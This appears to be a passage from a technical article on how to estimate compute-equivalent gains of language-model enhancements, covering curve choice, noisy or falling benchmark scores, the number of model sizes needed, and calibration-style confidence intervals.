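The second step has the advantage that each model supplies many data points, because loss and accuracy can both be measured repeatedly during training. Bhagia and colleagues had about 1,400 pairs of values to fit from only sixteen models. They still added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy, because the fit could otherwise fail when the small models did badly on a noisy benchmark. The ceiling in their method is therefore also partly an assumption.

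To get a compute-equivalent gain from a two-step fit, one runs it backwards. The enhanced model's score gives a loss, and the loss gives a compute. With the sigmoid above, the first reading is

L = L₀ − (1/k) ln(a/(accuracy − b) − 1),

and at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters the second is

C = (λ/(L − E))^(1/η).

The calculation uses the loss at which an unenhanced model would match the enhanced model's score, not the enhanced model's own loss.

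The second reading magnifies any error in the first because η is usually small. If η is 0.15, an error of 5 per cent in L − E changes the compute by a factor of about 1.4. The first reading is also unreliable near the ceiling, because a small difference in accuracy there corresponds to a large difference in loss.

Researchers disagree about whether a two-step fit predicts accuracy better than a direct one. When Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from model size and data in one step, their average error rose above 30 points. Krajewski and colleagues found that direct fits did better. They trained models of up to 17B parameters in 130 experiments, fitted curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and used the curves to predict the scores of larger runs. Averaged over their benchmarks, a direct fit using a power law in log accuracy missed by 1.5 points, while two kinds of two-step fit missed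 by 4.4 and 4.7. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the larger errors to mistakes accumulating from one step to the next. On ARC-Challenge, a harder version of ARC-Easy, a two-step fit matched the training data more closely than one of their direct curves but extrapolated worse.

Part of the disagreement may come from how far each group extrapolated. Krajewski and colleagues predicted runs with at most 6.7 times the compute of the largest runs in their fit. Bhagia and colleagues predicted models with about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest of their small models. Neither result provides much evidence about reading off a gain in the thousands.

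For gains of up to about 7, the direct approach has the better record, but it still leaves some uncertainty. In a separate comparison, Krajewski and colleagues found that the direct power law missed by 5.6 points on GSM8K, its worst result among twelve benchmarks. At the slope of the Qwen2.5 line, an error of that size would change a gain by a factor of about 1.6.

### How good is the evidence for an S-shape?

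The broadest comparison of curves comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They combined about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models with more than 2,000 of their own, on six benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. Most of the models had been fine-tuned or otherwise post-trained. For each benchmark, they estimated the curve below which 98 per cent of the models at a given pretraining compute should fall.

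Zhang and colleagues tried four kinds of curve. The simplest was a constant, which ignores compute. The second divided the compute axis into bins and gave each bin its own constant. The third was a sigmoid with adjustable floor and ceiling. The last was a monotone spline, a curve made of smoothly joined pieces that can bend to fit the data but can never fall. They passed the spline through a sigmoid to keep its values between 0 and 100 per cent.

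A spline assumes less about shape than any of the formulas above, only that more compute never lowers the score and that the curve is smooth. Its inverse generally can't be written as a formula, but a computer can find the matching compute by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. If the spline is flat at exactly the enhanced score, a whole range of compute values matches. The earlier calculation used a rough version of this idea when it joined neighbouring Qwen2.5 scores with straight lines. Both methods are weak past the last data point, where the curve depends on the rule chosen for extending it.

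Zhang and colleagues tested the curves by sorting the models on a public leaderboard into four periods between 2022 and March 2025. They fitted each curve to one period and checked it against the next. The calibration error is the average gap between the intended 98 per cent and the share of models that fell below the curve, measured separately in each range of compute.

| Curve | Error in the period of the fit | Error in the next period |
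|---|---|---|
| Constant | 4.1% | 3.6% |
| Bins | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Monotone spline | 1.8% | 2.4% |
| Sigmoid | 1.8% | 2.2% |

Bins fitted their own period best, but their fit worsened more than any other curve's in the next period, which is the usual sign of overfitting. The sigmoid did best on later models, but it beat the spline by only 0.2 percentage points. The two were practically equal on Zhang and colleagues' other measure, which penalises a curve according to how far scores lie from it.

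This supports the sigmoid only indirectly as a baseline curve. A baseline curve describes the typical unenhanced model of one family, while Zhang and colleagues describe the best post-trained models of many families together. They also did not compare the sigmoid with straight lines or power laws, so their result does not show that it fits better than the log-linear curve. To avoid extrapolation, they tested each curve only at levels of compute that both periods covered. Where no extrapolation is needed, almost any sensible curve would do, at least for the 1.5B Qwen2.5 student.

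In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tested whether curves fitted to the early part of a long run could forecast its later success rate. They studied a different kind of training, reinforcement learning, in which a language model attempts problems and training strengthens the behaviour that led to correct answers. On a run of 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour), they fitted a sigmoid and a power law with an adjustable ceiling to the stretch between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours. The success rate eventually levelled off near 65 per cent. The sigmoid predicted a ceiling of 64.5 per cent, while the power law predicted 100 per cent.

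The power law was also unstable. When Khatri and colleagues started the fit at 5,000 hours instead of 1,500, its predicted ceiling dropped to 74 per cent, while the sigmoid's stayed at 64.5. The power law gave the right ceiling only when they fitted it to late stages of the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 hours. Far above its midpoint M, a sigmoid is almost exactly a power law, because 1 − q approaches (M/C)^B. A power law therefore fits the upper end of a sigmoid well, but fits poorly when the data include the lower part.

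That is a good argument against fitting a power law in the error rate to small, weak models. It only partly applies to compute-equivalent gains, because Khatri and colleagues varied the reinforcement-learning compute of a single model, whereas a baseline curve is fitted across many models with different amounts of pretraining compute. They also had about 75 measurements to fit, while there may be only five for a model family.

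The sigmoid can fail just as badly when it is fitted to few models, or weak ones. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) fitted a sigmoid with floor 0 and ceiling 100 to the smallest members of several families and compared its forecasts with the scores of the largest. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, it predicted that the 32B model would solve nearly all the problems on the AIME mathematics competition, but that model solved 12 per cent. For Delphi, a family built for studying the effects of scale, a sigmoid fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOP underestimated the 10²³ FLOP model's GSM8K score of 25.9 per cent by 13 points. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP reduced the error by only one point.

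Low scores alone don't determine which sigmoid to fit, because many different sigmoids are nearly flat over them and diverge only as scores rise. Van Adrichem and colleagues addressed this by making the benchmark easier in steps, for instance by showing the model part of a worked solution, so that small models score well above zero. They fitted a single sigmoid to compute and the amount of help together, then used its values at zero help to forecast scores on the original benchmark. Across the model families and benchmarks they tested, this reduced the median forecasting error from 21 points to 4.3. They did not calculate compute-equivalent gains, but the sigmoid at zero help could serve as a baseline curve on benchmarks like MATH, where the unenhanced scores alone were too low to show how the curve would bend.

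## What if scores are noisy, flat or falling?

A baseline curve gives a single compute value only if it rises through the enhanced model's score and never returns to it. The Qwen2.5 students met this condition because their scores without traces rose at every step in size. Scores on many other benchmarks rise less consistently, but the formula still returns a number for most of them.

### Slopes near zero

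With a log-linear fit, the gain is 10^(improvement / slope). The table shows this gain for an enhancement that adds ten points.

| Points added by a tenfold increase in compute | Gain |
|---|---|
| 20 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 100 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 10 billion |
| 0 | none, because the line never reaches the score |
| −1 | one ten-billionth |
| −5 | 0.01 |
| −10 | 0.1 |

The enhancement is equally good in every row. As a positive slope shrinks towards zero, the gain grows without limit. Once the slope turns negative, the gain drops to almost zero, then climbs back towards 1 as the line falls more steeply. Suppose the slope is known only to lie between −1 and 3 points per tenfold step. The gain could then be anything above about 2,000 if the slope is positive, undefined if it is zero, or a meaningless number close to zero if it is negative.

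### A gain of 0.05 for an improvement

A falling line produced one of the stranger figures in the 2023 survey. The scores came from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which studied whether the reasoning a model writes down is the reasoning behind its answer. One of its eight tests was AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra word problems. The paper's 175B model scored 28 per cent on AQuA when answering directly and 43 per cent with chain-of-thought prompting, the largest improvement on any of the eight tests.

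Davidson and colleagues used scores from the same study to estimate the gain from chain-of-thought prompting at 52B. They drew a log-linear curve through the unenhanced scores of the 52B and 175B models and found where it reached the 52B model's score with the prompting. The gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven tests, but 0.05 on AQuA. Taken literally, the AQuA figure means that an unenhanced model with a twentieth of the compute, or about 2.6B parameters, would do as well as the 52B model with the prompting.

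The cause is the sign of the slope. On AQuA the unenhanced 175B model scored lower than the unenhanced 52B model. Call the difference d points. The distance from 52B to 175B is log₁₀(175/52), or 0.53 of a tenfold step, so the slope is −d/0.53, or about −1.9d points per tenfold step. The logarithm of 0.05 is −1.3. Since the logarithm of the gain is the improvement divided by the slope,

improvement = −1.3 × (−1.9d) ≈ 2.5d.

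The product of two negative numbers is positive, so the prompts must have raised the 52B model's score. The gain was about 2.5 times the drop in the unenhanced score between 52B and 175B, so if that drop was 2 points, the prompts added about 5.

When the fitted line falls as models get larger, a bigger improvement in score gives a smaller gain. If the prompts had added twice as many points, the gain would have been 0.0025, and if they had lowered the score by as much as they actually raised it, the gain would have been 20. So a gain above 1 doesn't prove that the score improved. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the likeliest continuation of a text, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the 175B model's score by 4.7 points, yet the gain at 52B was 2, the highest of the eight. Either the prompts helped the 52B model and hurt the 175B one, or they lowered the 52B model's score too and the fitted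 line was falling, so the two negatives cancelled to give a gain above 1.

Davidson and colleagues called the AQuA figure meaningless. Applied to the same scores, their own rule for pair bounds would have given a very different answer. The 52B model with the prompts outscored the 175B model without them, so the gain should be above 175/52, or 3.4. That bound isn't reliable either, because it assumes that more compute never lowers the unenhanced score, and the scores here contradict that.

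The fall may be noise. Each AQuA question has five options, so guessing would score about 20 per cent, and the 175B model scored 28 per cent, only 8 points higher. On a test of 250 questions, that score has a standard error of 2.8 points, so two models with similar true scores could easily come out in the wrong order.

### Several crossings and sudden jumps

A curve can also rise, dip and rise again. Suppose that unenhanced models with 1B, 3B, 10B and 30B parameters, all trained on the same number of tokens, score 40, 46, 43 and 52, and that an enhanced 1B model scores 45. With model size on a log scale, straight lines between neighbouring points reach 45 at 2.5B, 4.5B and 12.8B.

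Which of the three to use depends on how one interprets the dip. Davidson and colleagues define the gain using the least compute that reaches a score, which points to 2.5. A pair bound compares the enhanced model with the 10B model it beats, which puts the gain above 10. If the dip is a fluke, a log-linear fit through all four scores is more sensible, and it gives 5.

Sudden jumps cause a different problem. The curve crosses the enhanced score only once, but the gain measures only how far the model was from the jump. Suppose that unenhanced models score 5 per cent at every compute up to 10²³ FLOP and 85 per cent just beyond it. An enhancement that lifts a 10²² FLOP model to 20 per cent has a gain of about 10, and so does one that lifts it to 80 per cent. If nobody has trained a model beyond the jump, the measured scores are flat and the gain can't be calculated.

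### From score noise to gain noise

Even a curve that truly rises can look irregular when the test has few questions. If a model answers a fraction p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1−p)/n). For a score of 50 per cent, that is 5 percentage points on 100 questions and 1.6 on 1,000.

How much such an error matters for the gain depends on how steep the curve is at that score. A sigmoid with floor 0 and ceiling 1 has a slope of βp(1−p) per tenfold step in compute, where β is the exponent B of the earlier formula times ln 10. An error of dp in the enhanced score therefore shifts the matching compute by

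dp/(βp(1−p))

tenfold steps. The sigmoid for the Qwen2.5 students has a β of about 1.2. Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, fitted a sigmoid to scores on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and got nearly the same slope, 1.16.

With β at 1.2, a two-point error at a score of 50 per cent shifts the base-10 logarithm of compute by 0.02/(1.2 × 0.25), or 0.067, which changes the gain by a factor of about 1.2. At 95 per cent, the same error shifts the logarithm by 0.35, which changes the gain by a factor of 2.2. The last two columns of the table use one standard error instead of a fixed two points.

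| Enhanced score | Error of two points | One standard error, 100 questions | One standard error, 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 90% | 1.5 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.3 |

These factors rely on the curve being straight over the width of the error, which is only roughly true near the ceiling. At a score of 95 per cent, moving up two points changes the gain by a factor of 2.8, while moving down two points changes it by a factor of 2.0. A log-linear fit hides the problem because it converts two points into the same factor at every score.

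On multiple-choice tests, compute-equivalent gains are less certain near the guessing score than near 100 per cent. The curve flattens equally at both ends, but the standard error shrinks only near 100 per cent. Near the guessing score it stays large because the number of lucky guesses varies. On a test with 1,000 four-option questions, a sigmoid between 25 and 100 per cent with the same β gives an uncertainty factor of 1.3 at a score of 95 per cent and 1.8 at 30 per cent.

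So far, this covers only the chance variation from which questions are on the test. Differences in how researchers run the test can change scores much more. Lifland and colleagues collected four published HumanEval scores for GPT-4, answering without worked examples, of 67, 80, 82 and 87 per cent. All four papers used the same problems, so the choice of questions can't explain the spread. Prompts, settings and updates to the model may all have contributed. On the HumanEval sigmoid, the highest score corresponds to nearly 11 times as much compute as the lowest. Scores from a single research group with a single set-up are therefore more useful than a larger collection from many papers.

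### How common irregular curves are

The broadest count comes from Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They went back to the 46 tasks on which Gadre and colleagues had tested their models and sorted the plots by shape. Only 18 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably. The other 28 fell into five groups:

- inverse, where better models score lower
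- nonmonotonic, where the score changes direction
- noisy, where an improvement is visible but the points scatter widely
- trendless, where nothing is visible
- breakthrough, where the score stays low and then climbs steeply

The count doesn't translate directly into a failure rate for compute-equivalent gains. Lourie and colleagues plotted scores against pretraining loss, not compute, and their models came from several training corpora, not one family. Their test was also stricter than a gain requires, because they counted a plot as predictable only if a simple transformation of the loss made it a straight line, which matters for forecasting. A breakthrough curve fails that test, but one can still read a gain off it if the measured models cover the steep part. Inverse, nonmonotonic and trendless curves do break the calculation.

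The same task can also produce differently shaped curves in different studies. Lourie and colleagues compared two research groups' results on ten tasks and found different trends on three of them. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, was nonmonotonic in the first set of results and followed a clean curve in the second, where the questions had a different number of answer options. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, looked trendless in the second set only because those models covered too narrow a range of loss. Lourie and colleagues excluded one of the ten tasks, a test of social common sense called SIQA, from their analysis because the first group's testing software had shipped with wrong answers marked as correct, an error that can flatten a curve.

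A study of diffusion language models shows what researchers do about this in practice. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*, compared ordinary autoregressive models, which write from left to right, with diffusion models, which fill in masked words in a flexible order. They tested ten kinds of model at five levels of compute, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ FLOP, on eleven benchmarks, and discarded three:

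- WinoGrande, which asks what a pronoun refers to, stayed at chance. The average score at 10²⁰ FLOP was 50.8 per cent, where guessing gives 50.
- BoolQ scores fell as compute grew.
- COPA, a test of cause and effect, did rise, but it has only 100 questions. Each score had a standard error of 4.8 points, against at most 2 for every other benchmark. In an average of nine benchmarks, COPA alone would have supplied about two thirds of the variance.

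### What the remedies hide

This screening removes the worst curves, but the threshold is lenient. SIQA passed because its average score rose by clearly more than its standard error, yet a line fitted to the autoregressive models' five SIQA scores rises by only 0.8 points per tenfold increase in compute. The same models improve by 9 points per tenfold increase on HellaSwag. An enhancement that added two points would therefore have a compute-equivalent gain of about 300 on SIQA and 1.7 on HellaSwag.

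The timing of the screening also matters. Wang and colleagues chose their benchmarks after seeing the scores. Keeping only the curves that rose means keeping some that rose by luck, which makes the slopes too steep and the gains too small. Choosing benchmarks in advance avoids this, but the choice then has to rely on other people's results, which may not carry over, as the CommonsenseQA case shows. Both approaches drop the tasks where compute does little, and those may be the tasks where an enhancement is most useful. A published gain should come with a list of the excluded benchmarks.

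Averaging several benchmarks smooths the curve. Four of the autoregressive models' eight remaining curves fall at least once between neighbouring levels of compute, but the average of all eight rises at every step. The next table uses the scores published by Wang and colleagues to test what averaging conceals. It divides a diffusion model's training compute, 10²⁰ FLOP, by the compute at which the autoregressive baseline reaches the same score, found by joining neighbouring points on the baseline's curve.

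| Benchmark | Diffusion model's score | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 29.6 | 1.2 |
| RACE | 32.0 | 1.2 |
| SciQ | 68.5 | 1.5 |
| HellaSwag | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| ARC-Easy | 39.2 | 5.4 |
| PIQA | 61.0 | 9 or 14 (two crossings) |
| OpenBookQA | 26.8 | 13 |
| SIQA | 36.7 | above 16 (below every baseline score) |
| Average of the eight | 40.9 | 2.7 |

Averaging the benchmark scores reduces noise, but the resulting ratio still depends on which tests are included. The average gives a ratio of 2.7, while the separate benchmarks give ratios from 1.2 to more than 16. Three benchmarks with steep curves, LAMBADA, SciQ and HellaSwag, dominate the average and supply about 60 per cent of its rise. Wang and colleagues found a much higher ratio, 12.8, by matching loss on ordinary text. Sampling error is too small to explain the difference, because the diffusion model's average would have to be about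 4 points lower, and the standard error of the average is at most 0.7.

A combined index is a more elaborate average. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by assuming that

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is the standard sigmoid, each model has one capability, and each benchmark has its own difficulty and slope. A single benchmark can't separate models that all score near zero or near the ceiling, but an index can, because other benchmarks take over where one runs out. WinoGrande shows the need for this. It was too hard to be of any use for the small models in the diffusion study, and Ho and colleagues give it as an example of a test that strong reasoning models would ace. One could fit capability against compute within a family and read off a gain from that curve.

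Combining benchmarks into one index assumes that a single number describes a model, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the index predicted on a benchmark of software repairs and worse on one that uses images. This assumption is especially a problem for post-training enhancements, which are often narrow. A calculator that greatly improves arithmetic scores would barely change an index built from 38 benchmarks, so its compute-equivalent gain would come out close to 1.

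Finer-grained metrics can smooth out jumps and flat stretches. Bhagia and colleagues' task loss, for example, depends on the probability the model gives to the right answer, which may improve long before the model's answer changes. Such metrics don't always help: Lourie and colleagues cite research in which some jumps persisted under other metrics. Estimating a compute-equivalent gain also requires scoring the enhanced model on the same metric, which can be difficult. A verifier that picks one of 100 written solutions produces a final answer, not a probability comparable with the unenhanced model's. General text loss is a fallback, but it requires choosing which text to measure loss on. In one comparison by Lourie and colleagues, which of two training corpora seemed to give better results at equal loss depended on whether they measured loss on web text or computer code.

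One can also force the curve to rise. The simplest method replaces any neighbouring scores that are in the wrong order with their average. In the example with scores of 40, 46, 43 and 52, the middle two both become 44.5, and the enhanced score of 45 now has a single match at 10.8B. But an enhanced score of 44 would have matched at 2.7B. A one-point difference in the score now changes the gain by a factor of 4, because the correction flattened the curve where the data were ambiguous. For AQuA, the method would flatten the falling line and turn the gain of 0.05 into no gain at all. That result is less misleading, but a reader who sees only the corrected curve can't tell that the larger model scored lower.

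The remaining option is to report a range or give no estimate. For the dipping curve, reporting "between 2.5 and 13" hides very little. Leaving out an estimate can bias a survey. Davidson and colleagues gave no gain for two of their enhancements, Tree of Thoughts (a program that has a model explore many lines of reasoning) and Parsel (one that splits a programming problem into parts), because they lacked data. They also considered the gain meaningless wherever an enhancement lets a model do something that no unenhanced model can. Any "typical" gain then excludes some of the enhancements that most change what a model can do.

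### Does a high gain only show that compute doesn't help?

Lifland and colleagues set out to extend the 2023 survey into a trend over time, but came to doubt compute-equivalent gain as a unit. They point out that a high gain on a benchmark may only mean that extra compute does little for that skill, and that the gain could be infinite where scores fall with scale. They regard a very high gain as slight evidence of strong performance and substantial evidence that scaling is slowing down, at least in that domain. They tentatively advise tracking raw scores instead, especially over long periods, though they see some value in the gain for small, local changes.

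Davidson and colleagues had already listed the flat-curve problem as a limitation of their survey. They said that experiments can identify the misleading cases, and that researchers can then correct or exclude those estimates.

This works for falling curves, and two unenhanced scores were enough to reveal the problem with the AQuA figure. It works less well for curves that rise a little, because nobody has said how shallow a slope must be before the gain should be disregarded. The survey kept a bound of more than 220 for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to use a web browser, combined with choosing the best of several answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose questions invite common misconceptions, the 760-million-parameter model improved more from this enhancement than from scaling to 175 billion parameters. The bound would be the same whether browsing helped enormously or a larger GPT-3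 was hardly better at avoiding misconceptions.

An infinite gain can also be correct. If a task requires acting on the internet, no amount of pretraining will make up for the lack of a connection. That is useful to know, but an infinite gain does not measure how well the connected model performs.

Raw scores avoid these problems, but points on different benchmarks have no common unit, which is the problem compute-equivalent gains were meant to solve. Publishing the improvement and the slope next to the gain would meet most of the objection with almost no extra work. For example, an enhancement that adds 40 points where each tenfold increase in compute adds 20 has a gain of 100. So does one that adds 4 points where each tenfold increase adds 2, but there a two-point error in the enhanced score would change the gain by a factor of 10.

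## How many model sizes are enough?

A slope needs at least two model sizes, and several published gains rest on exactly two. Suppose a larger unenhanced model has r times the compute of a smaller one and scores δ points higher, and an enhancement adds Δ points to the smaller one. The line through the two unenhanced scores has a slope of δ/log₁₀ r points per tenfold step, so the log-linear formula becomes

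gain = 10^(Δ log₁₀ r/δ) = r^(Δ/δ).

If the enhancement adds as many points as the extra compute did, Δ/δ is 1 and the gain is r. The choice of denominator changed the 1.5B student's gain from 3.9 to 5.8, but it makes no difference here because the line passes exactly through the smaller model's score.

### Published gains from two sizes

LATS (Language Agent Tree Search) is a program in which a language model tries out actions, explores the promising ones further and reflects on its failures. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of multi-step questions, LATS scored 71, while ReAct, a simpler program that alternates reasoning with actions, scored 32. To convert this 39-point difference into compute, Davidson and colleagues used a slope from a different paper, in which GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 15 points with plain prompts. They estimated that GPT-4 used ten times as much compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain was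 10^(39/15), or about 400.

Their estimate for process-based verification works the same way. The baseline verifier was trained only on whether a solution's final answer was right. Training it on human judgements of every step added about 8 points on a mathematics benchmark. Using a model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute had raised the baseline score from 52 to 72 per cent, so the compute-equivalent gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

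The next table shows how such estimates change if δ is wrong by a fifth. The third row is from Lifland and colleagues, who estimated the gain from majority voting on GSM8K using one model each from two Google families, LaMDA and PaLM.

| Enhancement | r | Δ | δ | Gain | Gain if δ is 20% smaller | Gain if δ is 20% larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LATS | 10 | 39 | 15 | 400 | 1,800 | 150 |
| Process-based verification | 200 | 8 | 20 | 8 | 14 | 5.8 |
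| Majority voting | 7 | 10.6 | 39.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

With an error of up to three points in δ, the gain for LATS could be anywhere from 150 to 1,800. Even rounding δ changes the result. Lifland and colleagues use 14.8 in one of their HotpotQA calculations and 15 in the others, and with 14.8 the LATS gain would be 430. The compute ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 is also a guess, because OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. The gain is 66 if GPT-4 took 5 times the compute of GPT-3.5, and 2,400 if it took 20 times.

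The exponent Δ/δ explains the difference between the rows. When it is below 1, the matching model lies between the two measured ones and errors shrink. For LATS it is 2.6, so the estimate depends on the line continuing to a model with 40 times GPT-4's compute.

It isn't clear what the 39 points measure. Davidson and colleagues describe them as the improvement over ReAct, but Lifland and colleagues list the same gain of 400 for LATS alone and give about 1,800 for LATS and ReAct together. Davidson and colleagues called their figure of 400 very uncertain because it rested on two data points. They left it out of their summary table, which instead gives agents a gain above 10 on HumanEval. The table does include the gain of 8 for process-based verification, which also rests on two data points.

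### What a third size can reveal

A straight line, a power law, and a sigmoid with a fixed floor and ceiling can each fit any two points exactly. With only two model sizes, the fitting error is therefore zero whether the curve is right or badly wrong.

The Qwen2.5 students without traces come in five sizes, which form ten pairs. The line through each pair gives an estimate of the gain for the 1.5B student with traces. Nine of the estimates fall between 2.4 and 4.4. The tenth, from the 0.5B and 1.5B students, is 29, because the 1.5B student without traces scored low, which makes the line far too shallow. Someone who had trained only those two students would have had no reason to doubt this estimate. Adding the 3B student would have exposed the error, because the line predicts a score of 28 for it and it scored 39.9.

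Davidson and colleagues asked for three model sizes before using a fitted curve, the fewest that can reveal a poor fit. Estimating the gain's margin of error is harder.

### Reading off as calibration

Statisticians call this problem calibration, or inverse regression. For example, a chemist measures an instrument's response to several known concentrations, fits a line, and uses it to estimate an unknown sample's concentration from the response. Here the known concentrations are the compute of the unenhanced models, the responses are their scores, and the unknown sample is the enhanced model. According to *A Dynamic Approach to Linear Statistical Calibration* (2014), Eisenhart offered the first solution in 1939, fitting response against concentration and inverting the line. Davidson and colleagues use the same procedure.

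For a straight line, the approximate standard error of the logarithm of the matching compute is

(s/b) · √(1 + 1/n + (x₀ − x̄)²/Sxx).

The enhanced model's own compute is known, so this is also the standard error of the logarithm of the gain. The symbols, with their values for the 1.5B student, are:

- b, the slope of the line: 25.7 points per tenfold step
- s, the scatter of the unenhanced scores around the line: 3.4 points
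- n, the number of unenhanced sizes: 5
- x₀, the base-10 logarithm of the matching size in billions of parameters: 0.77
- x̄, the average logarithm of the five sizes: 0.47
- Sxx, the sum of the squared distances of the five logarithms from that average: 1.28

To get s, one adds up the squared misses, divides by n − 2 and takes the square root. The divisor is n − 2 rather than n because the line's slope and intercept are both estimated from the same five scores, which is why s is larger than the typical miss of 2.7 given earlier.

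Dividing s by b converts the scatter from points to tenfold steps, giving 0.134 here. The 1 under the root accounts for scatter in the enhanced model's own score, 1/n for uncertainty in the line's height, and the last term for uncertainty in its slope. The slope's uncertainty matters more the further the matching model is from the middle of the data. The root is 1.13, so the standard error is 0.15 of a tenfold step.

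With so few scores, the usual multiplier of 2 makes a 95 per cent interval too narrow. The right multiplier comes from Student's t-distribution, and American Laboratory's *Statistics in Analytical Chemistry* gives n − 2 as the degrees of freedom for a straight line fitted to n points. With three degrees of freedom the multiplier is 3.18, so the interval extends 0.48 in log10 units each way, a factor of 3.0. The interval for the gain of 3.9 therefore runs from 1.3 to about 12.

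The interval is wider than the bracket of 2 to 4.7, which came from comparing scores as if they were exact. It allows for the possibility that the 3B student scored high by chance or the 7B student scored low by chance.

Most of the interval's width comes from the 1 under the root, which accounts for the scatter in the enhanced student's single score. If we treat that score, 43.7, as exact, the 1 drops out, the standard error falls to 0.07, and the interval narrows to a factor of 1.7 either way, or 2.3 to 6.5. The wider interval is safer to report, but it assumes that scores vary as much among students with traces as among those without. If they vary less, the right width is somewhere in between.

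The same approach works for a curve. NIST, the US standards institute, gives equations for the two ends of the interval, which a computer can solve numerically for any fitted function. The sigmoid is a straight line in log-odds, so the formula above still applies. It gives 4.0, with an interval extending a factor of 3.0 either way. For this student, changing the curve matters little compared with the noise.

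### The rival estimator

In 1967 Krutchkoff proposed instead fitting concentration against response, so that the unknown can be read directly from the fitted equation, and found in simulations that this gave smaller squared errors on average. Fitting this way slightly lowers the gains for the Qwen2.5 students, from 3.9 to 3.8 for the 1.5B student and from 6.7 to 5.8 for the 14B.

Krutchkoff's estimator, which regresses compute on score, pulls every answer towards the middle of the data. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* (2017) cites a result that it is the best estimate by squared error under a particular prior for the unknown. That prior may suit a laboratory whose samples resemble its standards, but it is a poor assumption for an enhancement that may be worth far more compute than any model in the family had. Fox (1991), in *Interval Estimation in Calibration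 Models*, also notes that the reversed regression breaks the usual assumption that the variable on the horizontal axis has no error. Pretraining compute is known much more precisely than a benchmark score, so compute belongs on the horizontal axis, and the older method of regressing score on compute and inverting the fit is the natural choice.

### Intervals without an end

The standard error above is an approximation that works when the slope is well determined. The exact calculation treats the answer as the ratio of the distance in points between the average score and the enhanced score to the slope. Fieller's theorem gives confidence intervals for such ratios, and Fox shows how to apply it to calibration. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explains that the intervals are exact if the errors are normally distributed.

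At each possible matching compute, the line predicts a score with a margin of error, and the interval contains every compute value where the enhanced score falls within that margin. Far from the data, the predicted score moves away from the enhanced score by b points per tenfold step in compute. The margin also widens, because the effect of a small error in the slope grows with distance, and the rate of widening approaches t·s/√Sxx, where t is the multiplier from Student's distribution.

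If the prediction rises faster (at rate b) than its margin widens, it eventually exceeds the enhanced score by more than the margin, and the interval ends. If the margin widens faster, no amount of compute is large enough to be ruled out. The margin's rate is proportional to s/√Sxx, the standard error of the slope, so the interval is finite only when the slope differs significantly from zero. *Ratios* (2007) describes two kinds of infinite interval: the data may rule out only a stretch of values in the middle, or may rule out nothing at all. *A Statistical Perspective on Inverse and Inverse Regression Problems* calls an interval that includes every value "of course useless", but such an interval correctly reflects the uncertainty when the true slope might be zero.

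For the five Qwen2.5 students without traces, the slope is 8.5 times its standard error, well above the required 3.18. The exact interval for the 1.5B student's gain is 1.3 to 14, with a slightly higher upper end than the approximate interval. The difference grows with extrapolation. The 14B student's gain, read off the line, is 6.7, with an approximate interval of 1.2 to 36 and an exact one of 1.8 to 79. Both intervals assume that the straight line continues that far, which the comparison of curves put in doubt.

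### From three sizes to twenty

With three sizes, only one degree of freedom is left and the multiplier rises to 12.7. The 0.5B, 3B and 14B students, which are about as well spread as three can be, give a gain of 3.4, close to the 3.9 from all five. The line accounts for 99.1 per cent of the variance in their scores, but its slope is only 10.8 times its standard error. Because that is less than 12.7, the exact interval does not exclude any value of the gain, however small or large. With three points, the interval is finite only if the line accounts for more than 99.4 per cent of the variance.

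The five students form ten such groups of three. The gains from all ten lie between 3.3 and 4.7, but in eight of them the interval has no upper limit. In the group of 1.5B, 7B and 14B, the points lie almost exactly on a line, and the interval is only 2.6 to 7.4. Three scores are too few to estimate the scatter reliably, so the width of the interval is largely luck. The point estimates are steadier than the intervals suggest, but the ten groups overlap and share one enhanced score, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were independent.

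The table shows the approximate factor either way for different numbers of model sizes, assuming the same scatter and slope as for the Qwen2.5 students and a matching model in the middle of the data.

| Unenhanced sizes | Multiplier t | Factor either way | Factor if the enhanced score is exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12.7 | 91 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 4.3 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
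| 10 | 2.3 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 |

Adding a fourth size helps far more than adding any later one. Beyond five or six, extra sizes barely lower the values in the third column, which can never fall below 1.8 no matter how many unenhanced models someone trains. By then, almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the enhanced model's single score.

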